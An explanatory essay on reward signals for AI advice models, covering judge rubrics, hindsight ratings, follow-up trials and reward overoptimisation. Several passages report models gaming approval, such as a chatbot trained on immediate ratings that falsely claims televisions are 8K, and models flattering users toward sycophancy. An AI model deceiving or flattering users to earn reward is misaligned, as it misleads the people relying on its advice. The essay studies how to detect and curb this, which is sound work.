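Under the original line, a judge might score the replies 5, 2 and 1, which become rewards of 1.00, 0.25 and 0. Training would favour the first reply because it agrees with him.

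Reversing the line wouldn't repair it. The rubric that suppresses courtesy in the twenty-value experiment rewards blunt corrections without softening language, and a judge using it might put C ahead of B. A better repair would separate his feelings from his claim about his friend:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the hurt he described | +2 | Yes | Yes | No |
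| Says when a claim about her motives goes beyond the evidence | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a step he can undo before one he can't | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats an unsupported claim about her motives as fact | −4 | Yes | No | No |
| Score | | −2/7 = −0.29 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

B now gets the highest reward. With GRPO, the cold reply, C, would also become more common at first, because its reward of 0.71 is above the group's average of 0.48. Once the model had stopped producing replies like A, the average of B and C would be 0.86, and training would start to discourage C. A developer who stopped training too early might conclude that the rubric had made the model colder.

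The word "unsupported" matters because evidence can make agreement reasonable. Suppose the man also pastes in a message in which his friend says she had only ever pretended to like him. A reply that insists he can't know how she felt would then be wrong. The developer can test the rubric by having the judge score the same three replies with and without that message. If reply A's score doesn't rise when the message is included, the judge is penalising agreement even when the man is right.

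## Checking the signals against what happens after the advice

The repaired rubric gave its highest score to the reply that suggested the man ask his old friend why she hadn't invited him to her wedding. That score doesn't show whether he asked her, what she said, or whether he was glad of it a month later. To find out, a developer has to contact him again. The developer can ask whether he took the advice and, if he did, how he rates it now. Some weeks later, the developer can measure his well-being or ask whether he and his friend are speaking. Some advice also has objective results, such as a new job or a change in income.

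### Whether people followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 adults in the UK. Participants chose health, careers or relationships, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o. These groups differed in how much the model's instructions stressed safety, how concrete its advice was meant to be, and whether it had the person's details. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby. About 95 per cent of participants completed a second survey two to three weeks later.

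In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent of participants reported that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. The hobby group's rate makes the first figure less striking, since a chat about board games also produces suggestions that people can follow. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

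People didn't become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60 per cent followed advice that AI graders rated as high-stakes, and 62 per cent of those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice they got. How safe or concrete people found the advice straight after the chat didn't predict whether they followed it. The model's overall sycophancy didn't either, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model flattered them.

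Whether people follow advice is a better measure of its influence than of its quality, and a developer who used it as a reward would train the model to persuade. It's still worth recording, because advice that hardly anyone follows can't do much good, and later results are hard to interpret without knowing who acted on the advice.

### Ratings given with hindsight

A person who has acted on advice knows more than someone who has only read it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed using this in training through reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome of the advice before judging it, so training doesn't have to wait for real consequences.

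The main test simulated an online shop. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer can't. In ordinary training, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In the hindsight version, the customer first decides whether to buy, and a simulator reveals whether the purchase met the requirement. The rater then chooses between two such conversations. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the simulator and the rater, so no people took part in the training itself. It produced 11,000 comparisons for each task.

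The theory behind the method compares two expected values of the user's utility $U$, which is how well things turn out given what the user decides to do:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $b$ is what the user believes about it after reading the reply, and $w$ is what the simulator assumes. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that a 4K television is 8K, and the customer is 90 per cent sure it's telling the truth, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the hindsight value is −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying, but it can't change the hindsight value as long as the simulator never sees the conversation.

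As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions were 8K, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions were. When Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

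The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learnt whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
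| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost identically, although one had led many of them to buy the wrong thing. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on immediate approval. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. How well approval works as a signal may therefore depend on the model's earlier training.

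The shop is an unusually easy case, however, because the simulator only had to look up the resolution in a table. For the man and his friend, it would have to invent her reply. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the model no incentive to deceive the user, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the model said. That seems right, but a simulator that overestimates how well apologies work would still reward a model for recommending them, even if the recommendation was honest. The researchers expect that situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

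Real hindsight ratings also have problems. Luettgau and colleagues asked people at follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group.

### Well-being weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues also combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had gained 0.09 less on this score than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage over the hobby chat was probably very small. The paper's abstract says that advice temporarily reduced well-being, but this is relative to the hobby group, whose well-being had briefly risen. The trial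 had no group that skipped the chat, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only one conversation, with an added filter that blocked harmful replies.

Two trials from 2026 exposed people to AI for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as end a friendship or neglect their sleep. After the sessions, people with the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice.

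Yet users of the sycophantic version reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions over the three weeks, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A developer choosing between the two versions on session ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, which did worse on this measure. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory and the difference was a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ detectably in time spent with other people, in how well others understood them, or in their general mood.

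Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, followed 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress for six months. Half received free access to an app that combines an AI conversational agent with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and the others had to wait until the trial ended. Access improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Across the follow-up surveys, 50 per cent of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62 per cent of those without. The improvement lasted although fewer than 10 per cent were still active users at six months, so a developer who judged the app by continued use would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

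This result is compatible with Luettgau and colleagues' finding. The women in Mexico were distressed, could use a structured programme repeatedly, and were compared with women who had no app. The UK participants came from the general population and had one chat, and their comparison group also talked to GPT-4o. The Mexican trial tested a whole product, so it can't show which replies helped. None of the three trials reports whether any particular quarrel ended.

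### Objective results

A developer can check business advice against the revenue and profit of the businesses that received it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in which randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs received an assistant based on GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to carry out different suggestions.

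All four signals would be poor at detecting this, because they score the text of a reply. If the same list of suggestions helps a capable owner and hurts a struggling one, part of its quality depends on who reads it. A safer reply might contain fewer suggestions, or explain how to choose between them.

Job-search advice can be checked at several points. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments in France, with 18,947 and 30,973 job seekers, that recorded clicks, applications and hires. Clicks come soonest, but the job seekers presumably care most about being hired. Early measures can mislead here too. In another randomised experiment, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), recommending occupations changed how people searched but did not measurably improve their re-employment. Pessimistic job seekers largely ignored the suggested occupations, yet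 their chances of finding work improved.

### The path not taken

Outcomes don't provide the ground truth that the four signals lack, because they show only how one choice went. If the man asks his friend for an explanation, he will never know how sending the angry message would have gone.

Change over time is a poor substitute for comparison with a control group. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot scored 9.84 points lower on a measure of distress a month later, but the control group's score also fell by 7.26 points, so about three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Change over time can also mislead about harm. In each group of Luettgau and colleagues' trial, including the hobby group, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people got worse by enough to cross a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. A developer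 who followed up only the people who had sought advice might have blamed the model for every such case among them.

Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't can also mislead. In the UK trial, people who followed the advice improved more, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

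Randomisation deals with this for groups. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied people who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to leave a job, and agreed to toss a coin. Those who made a change were happier months later, but Levitt points out that the change need not have been the cause. Comparing people by the result of their toss gives better evidence. Those whose toss came up for making a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose toss came up for staying put. For the accountant who wants to open a bakery, this average result is a reason to take leaving seriously if she is truly undecided.

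Luck also affects the outcome. The man might follow sound advice and ask his friend for an explanation, but the conversation could go badly because she lost her job that day. A model trained on that one result would learn that asking was a mistake.

### Missing replies and moving standards

People who answer a follow-up may differ from those who don't. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the companion app Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 people replied about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates who is likely to reply and adjusts the results, but this method depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. Randomised trials have the same problem if one group drops out more than another. Angelucci and colleagues found no sign of uneven dropout in their main surveys, but the women with the app were 9 percentage points less likely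 to answer weekly messages about their mood. The researchers therefore calculated how far the missing answers could have shifted the result.

The developer also has to choose what to ask in the questionnaire. Ending the friendship might look like good advice if the developer measures the man's distress after a month, because he has stopped waiting for her to call, but it looks like bad advice if the developer counts the friends he still has. Choosing between these measures is a judgement about how he should live.

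Advice can also change the standard by which people judge their lives. After three weeks with the sycophantic model, participants were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a model leads people to expect more of human relationships. If so, someone might rate the same kind of evening with a sister lower in the third week than in the first.

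The man could be talked out of caring about his friend and then report that he was content. The developer could guard against this by recording what the man wanted before he got any advice, and judging the result by that. But then advice that gave him good reasons to change his mind would count as a failure.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to compare two policies for people in quarrels. Under one, the model suggests hearing the other person's side before doing anything drastic. Under the other, it sympathises and helps to write whatever message the user has in mind. A month later, everyone rates their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Ratings have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, and the developer wants to detect an average difference $\delta$ of 0.2. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference,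 the number of people needed for each policy is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 4 \times 7.84}{0.04} = 1{,}568$$

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The developer needs 3,136 replies in all, so if only 80 per cent of people answer the follow-up, it has to enrol 3,920. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

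| Difference in life satisfaction | In standard deviations | Replies needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.4 points | 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.2 points | 0.10 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 points | 0.05 | 6,272 |

Real trials often need more people than this. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned a five-day trial of relationship advice from personalised and ordinary models. To detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, they aimed for 380 people per group instead of 175, because they wanted at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and used a stricter threshold to allow for testing many outcomes. They recruited 992 people for three groups, somewhat short of their target.

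The calculation also assumes that the two policies always give different advice. If their advice differs in only one conversation in four, and satisfaction differs by 0.2 points in those conversations, the average difference falls to 0.05 points and the developer needs 25,088 replies per policy. Enrolling only people whose questions would get different answers would require far fewer replies. Measuring satisfaction before the advice would also help. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the original requirement from 1,568 replies per policy to about 800.

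Single outcomes make very weak training labels. If satisfaction ratings are roughly normally distributed and the better policy raises them by 0.1 standard deviations, a random person advised by that policy will be more satisfied than a random person advised by the worse one only about 53 per cent of the time. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, accepts that longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) still proposes converting them into constraints or numerical feedback. With effects this small, follow-up data will usually be more useful for comparing two finished models than for rewarding individual replies.

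### What outcomes can settle

Outcomes are more useful for the predictive part of an advice question than for the factual or value parts. With enough people and random assignment, researchers can learn whether asking for an explanation saves more friendships than sending an angry message, and roughly for whom. They can also test experts' guesses about long-term benefit. Before Angelucci and colleagues published their results, experts predicted that the app would improve mental health by about 0.12 standard deviations at eight weeks. The measured improvement at two months was about 0.30.

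Outcomes are usually a slow and expensive way to check facts. The customer could take a television home and discover that it isn't 8K, but the specification would have shown this before the sale. A follow-up is more useful for finding omissions nobody thought to look for, such as a cost that many people who opened a bakery hadn't expected.

Outcomes can inform a value judgment but not settle it. If a large trial showed that accountants who leave to open bakeries are happier after a year but have less in savings, an accountant considering the move would still have to decide how much of her savings the extra happiness was worth.

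## Combining signals and limiting how hard a model is trained on them

Results measured a month or a year later arrive too slowly to reward individual replies, so a developer still has to train on a mixture of the four signals.

| Signal | Cost | Volume | Delay | What the judge can see | Main bias | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd approval | Free where the site allows it | Hundreds of thousands of replies on large forums | Hours to days | One side of the story, the replies and usually their scores so far | Early replies and the forum's own tastes | Equally good replies get very different scores; minority views disappear |
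| Expert rating | About £8 a reply at £100 an hour | Hundreds or thousands of replies for most developers | Days to weeks | The question and the reply, often without important context | Each expert's own standard | Low agreement; averages that match no expert's view |
| Immediate user preference | Almost nothing per click | Very large, though most users give no opinion | Seconds to minutes | Their own circumstances, but not the outcome | Replies that take the user's side | Approval rises while the model challenges fewer false claims |
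| Model-generated judgement | Computing time | Over 100,000 scores in one small training run | Seconds | The text and the rubric | Whatever the rubric and the judge's own training favour | Steady scores that people don't share; replies written to fit the rubric |

Only user clicks and AI judges are cheap and quick enough to supply most of the reward for a general chatbot. Both can favour answers that agree with the user, so the slower signals are most useful for checking these two and limiting how hard the model is trained on them.

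### Choosing a role for each signal

For each of the factual, predictive and value parts of a question, the developer can start by ruling out any signal whose judge has no access to the information that decides the answer. Forum voters haven't read the employment contract of the accountant who wants to open a bakery, so their votes can't settle how much notice she owes. She could check the contract, but a confident wrong answer will please her until she does.

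The remaining signals can supply the reward, veto a reply or serve only as a check. For the accountant, the roles might look like this:

| Part of the question | Supplies the reward | Triggers a veto | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as her notice period | An AI judge with a rubric written by an employment lawyer | A false statement that could cost her a lot of money | The lawyer's own ratings of a random sample |
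| Predictions, such as whether sales would cover the rent | Agreement with the average forecast of several bakery owners | A forecast presented as a certainty | What happened to people who received the advice |
| Values, such as security against independence | Her answer to whether the reply took account of what she said she wanted | Telling her which of the two she ought to prefer | The same question a month later |

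Averaging makes sense when judges are trying to measure the same thing and their mistakes are at least partly independent, as with the bakery owners' forecasts. It doesn't make sense for her wish for independence and a forum's preference for caution, because the forum's preference isn't a noisy measurement of what she wants.

A veto suits failures that the rest of the reply can't make up for. A held-out check has to stay out of both the model's training data and the judge's.

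This scheme does not regularly use crowd votes. They may still be a good source of ideas to score with the other signals, such as trying a weekend market stall first.

### Weighted sums, constraints and vetoes

The simplest way to combine two signals is to add them. Reward models use arbitrary scales, so the developer first subtracts each signal's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

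$$R = w_1\,\frac{r_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_2-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

Training a separate reward model for each signal lets the developer see which part of the total reward is rising. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) did this with six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, and combined the models in an ensemble. The feedback was simulated and the tasks included making virtual robots walk, so the work demonstrates the technique but isn't evidence about advice.

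In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. In the invented example about the GPT-4o update, a flattering reply began to outscore a frank one when the weight on thumbs ratings rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

A constraint limits the trade. The developer maximises one signal and requires the average of the other to stay above a floor $c$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[r_1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_2] \ge c$$

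In practice, the training reward is $r_1 + \lambda r_2$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average of $r_2$ is below the floor and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is above the floor. The weakness is that the floor applies only to the average. If it requires 95 per cent of replies to be accurate, one in 20 can be wrong, and after training the errors will tend to be in the replies where they earn the most approval.

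A veto checks every reply and gives any that fails a fixed low reward, whatever its other merits. It also rejects some safe replies. Suppose 2 per cent of replies are dangerous, and the check catches 90 per cent of those but also rejects 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it rejects 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes. A model trained this way may learn to leave out anything specific enough to fail the check. Vetoes therefore work best on narrow questions that experts answer consistently, such as whether the reply states the right notice period.

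### Sending the hard cases to people

An AI judge can label most replies and leave people to label the ones it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way of finding those:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of replies, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. For each pair, the reward model's score for the rejected reply is subtracted from its score for the chosen one, and the pairs are sorted by this gap.
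3. Labels with a large positive gap stay. The method flips labels with a strongly negative gap automatically, and people label pairs starting from the edge of that group.
4. A new reward model learns from the labels that stayed and the human ones, with each human label counted several times, and the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7 per cent of the time. After people had labelled 6 per cent of the data, the reward model matched human preferences 89.6 per cent of the time. When people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead, the gain per label was about one-sixteenth as large. Repeating the process without any human labels barely improved on the initial result.

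The researchers then trained language models on the resulting data. On HH-RLHF, the model trained this way beat the starting model in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 55.7 per cent for a model trained entirely on human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the evaluation again relied on an AI's judgments.

The method finds labels that break GPT-4o's usual pattern, but it can't easily detect when the pattern itself is wrong. If GPT-4o prefers the flattering reply in most quarrels, the reward model will learn that preference, and those pairs will get large positive gaps and keep their labels. The few quarrels where GPT-4o preferred the frank reply will look like mistakes, and the method may flip them without anyone reading them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the confident region, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the data. For advice, it would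 be safer to have people also check a random sample from every topic, and to send experts every pair about suicide or psychosis regardless of the gap.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Experts can also correct a judge's average without relabelling everything. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of replies, and experts and the judge both score a small one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the corrected estimate as

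$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the large set that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the size of the small set. For reply $j$ in the small set, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the expert's, where 1 means acceptable and 0 means unacceptable.

Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 replies. On a separate 200 that experts also label, it accepts 30 that the experts reject and rejects 6 that they accept. It therefore overestimates the acceptance rate by (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 68 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is plus or minus 5.7 points, compared with 6.5 using the experts' labels alone. Combining the judge's 10,000 verdicts with the 200 expert labels is about as precise as using 260 expert labels alone. If the judge had made only 10 mistakes on the 200,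 with 8 wrong acceptances and 2 wrong rejections, the combination would have been about as precise as 800 expert labels.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each further judged reply makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. But in the example with 36 mistakes, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels, so a million more judged replies would hardly reduce it.

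The correction fixes the average but doesn't change individual scores. A judge that overrates flattering replies and underrates frank ones by the same amount may need no correction to its average, yet it would still reward the wrong replies. Training therefore needs a different correction. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a smaller set of human-labelled pairs to correct the DPO loss computed from AI labels. If different models wrote the replies in the two sets, it also reweights the human-labelled pairs. For example, a pair gets a weight of four if each of its replies was twice as likely to come from the model behind the AI-labelled set. When the two models write very differently, a handful of pairs can get most of the weight.

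Corrections for a judge's errors also become outdated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an estimate that stays unbiased when the new replies differ from the ones experts labelled, as long as an assumption about the judge holds. That assumption is hard to rely on once a model has trained against the judge, because training pushes the model toward replies that the judge overrates.

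### Keeping the spread of opinion

The methods so far usually give each reply a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when ratings depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by Borda count. This voting rule uses the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives, so it ignores how strongly raters prefer one reply to another.

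In their example, high-school students, mostly from well-off families, ask an assistant for advice on university admissions. The assistant could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose hearing about it is worth −1 to the 80 per cent who don't need it and 10 to the 20 per cent who do, while not hearing about it is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons with not mentioning it, so the model learns to leave it out.

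Distributional preference learning keeps the disagreement. In one version, the reward model gives each reply a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that reply A beats reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, as before. The developer can then calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between replies and not from hidden differences between raters.

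Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model's $r^2$ was 0.89 when trained on one half of the data, 0.77 when trained on the other, and 0.53 when trained on both. A developer who didn't know the raters had followed two different instructions could have discovered it from that drop.

The developer can also use the spread to make the reward more cautious, by rewarding a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean, such as $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for the 1st percentile. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The distributional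 models did worse than the ordinary one when they used the mean, so the improvement came from using the low percentile.

For advice, though, caution can favour bland replies that nobody minds. The result also depends on where each group's zero is set, which comparisons can't determine. With the values above, the worst case is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for silence, so a cautious reward favours silence. Suppose instead that hearing about the grant is worth 0 to low-income students and silence is worth −10. Their preference for hearing about it is exactly as strong as before, but the worst case for silence is now −10, so the cautious reward favours mentioning the grant.

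A split vote is also ambiguous. *ResponseRank* can use agreement between annotators as a sign of how strongly they prefer a reply, so it would treat a 60–40 split as a weak preference. But readers who split 60–40 over the accountant's bakery may have only slight preferences, or they may have strong preferences that conflict.

Ratings on a scale can separate these cases. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used some of the workers' answers to predict the spread of opinion among the rest. With five-point answers, a trained method needed about 44 per cent fewer people than a simple smoothed average to predict equally well, but it hardly helped with yes-or-no answers. A developer who wants to preserve the spread of opinion should therefore collect more than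 thumbs up and thumbs down.

### When more training makes the advice worse

Any combination of signals will still mis-score some answers, and training a model hard on it tends to favour the answers it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because enough human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

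They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that the usual drift penalty limits. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

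$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both constants differ by method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

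More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The drift penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO moved much further than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method isn't a good guide to a safe distance for the other.

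DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. DPO's better safety scores in the AdvisorQA experiment therefore don't justify training with it indefinitely.

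Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Beyond a budget of about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the budget by only about 2.3. In the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 40 per cent.

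The researchers tested the data part of the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1 per cent. This is much stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers in these tests and didn't train a language model with PPO.

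The gold standard in these experiments was itself a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture a second source of over-optimisation, the difference between the labels people give and what they actually want. That difference may matter more for advice, because training on a reward model that predicts users' approval perfectly can still produce advice that doesn't give them what they want.

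### An example with a perfect reward model

Suppose every reply has a quality $Q$ and an amount of validation $V$, which are independent standard normal variables. The reward is users' approval, $S = 0.6Q + 0.8V$, and the reward model predicts it without error. The true value of the reply is $T = Q - 0.3V^2$, so a little warmth does little harm, but extreme flattery or coldness does a lot.

Approval looks like a reasonable signal at first. The covariance of $S$ and $T$ is 0.6 and the variance of $T$ is 1.18, which gives a correlation of $0.6/\sqrt{1.18}$, or 0.55. But high approval comes from validation more than from quality. At a given $S$, the expected $Q$ is $0.6S$, the expected $V$ is $0.8S$, and $V$ still varies around that value with a variance of 0.36. The expected $V^2$ is therefore $0.64S^2 + 0.36$, and

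$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = 0.6S - 0.3(0.64S^2 + 0.36) = 0.6S - 0.192S^2 - 0.108$$

| Approval $S$ | Expected true value $T$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 | −0.36 |

The average reply before training has a true value of −0.3. Training improves the advice until approval reaches about 1.6, but by the time approval reaches 3.5, the advice is worse than it was at the start. If a model wrote 10 replies and kept the one with the highest approval, that reply would have an average true value of 0.29. With 1,000 replies to choose from, the average would fall to −0.20.

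The example also reproduces Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve. If training raises the average of $S$ by $s$ without changing its spread, the KL divergence is $s^2/2$, so $s = \sqrt{2}\,d$. The average of $T$ then rises by $0.6s - 0.192s^2$, or $d(0.85 - 0.38d)$.

A better signal would help more than additional data, which would make no difference because the reward model already predicts approval without error. If a judge could measure validation accurately, the developer could subtract $0.8V$ from the reward, leaving $0.6Q$, and training on that would keep improving the advice. A real judge would measure validation with some error, and a model trained hard enough would eventually exploit that error too.

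### Checks before and after release

An overall score can improve while the model gets worse at resisting false claims. Suppose a test has 800 messages with valid claims, which the model should agree with, and 200 with invalid claims, which it should challenge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with valid claims | 90% | 95% |
| Challenges invalid claims | 40% | 25% |
| Right response overall | 80% | 81% |

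The developer should therefore report the two groups separately and decide before training how large a drop in either would block the release. The invalid claims should include moral and personal ones, labelled by people where possible, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims of that kind.

Developers can use disagreement between signals as a warning during training. They might track the share of replies that fall in the top quarter on predicted approval but in the bottom quarter on an accuracy judge's scores, using cut-offs fixed on the starting model's replies. If that share rises from 2 to 6 per cent, someone should read those replies before training continues. This check will miss any bias that both signals share, so it works best with judges that have different training and instructions.

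The developer also needs to write down a stopping rule before anyone sees the results. At fixed KL distances, experts could rate a fresh sample of replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If the average rating failed to improve at two checks in a row, training would stop and the developer would go back to the best-rated version. The rule that the budget should grow with $\log M$ can help plan the checks, but it doesn't give the exact distance for a particular model.

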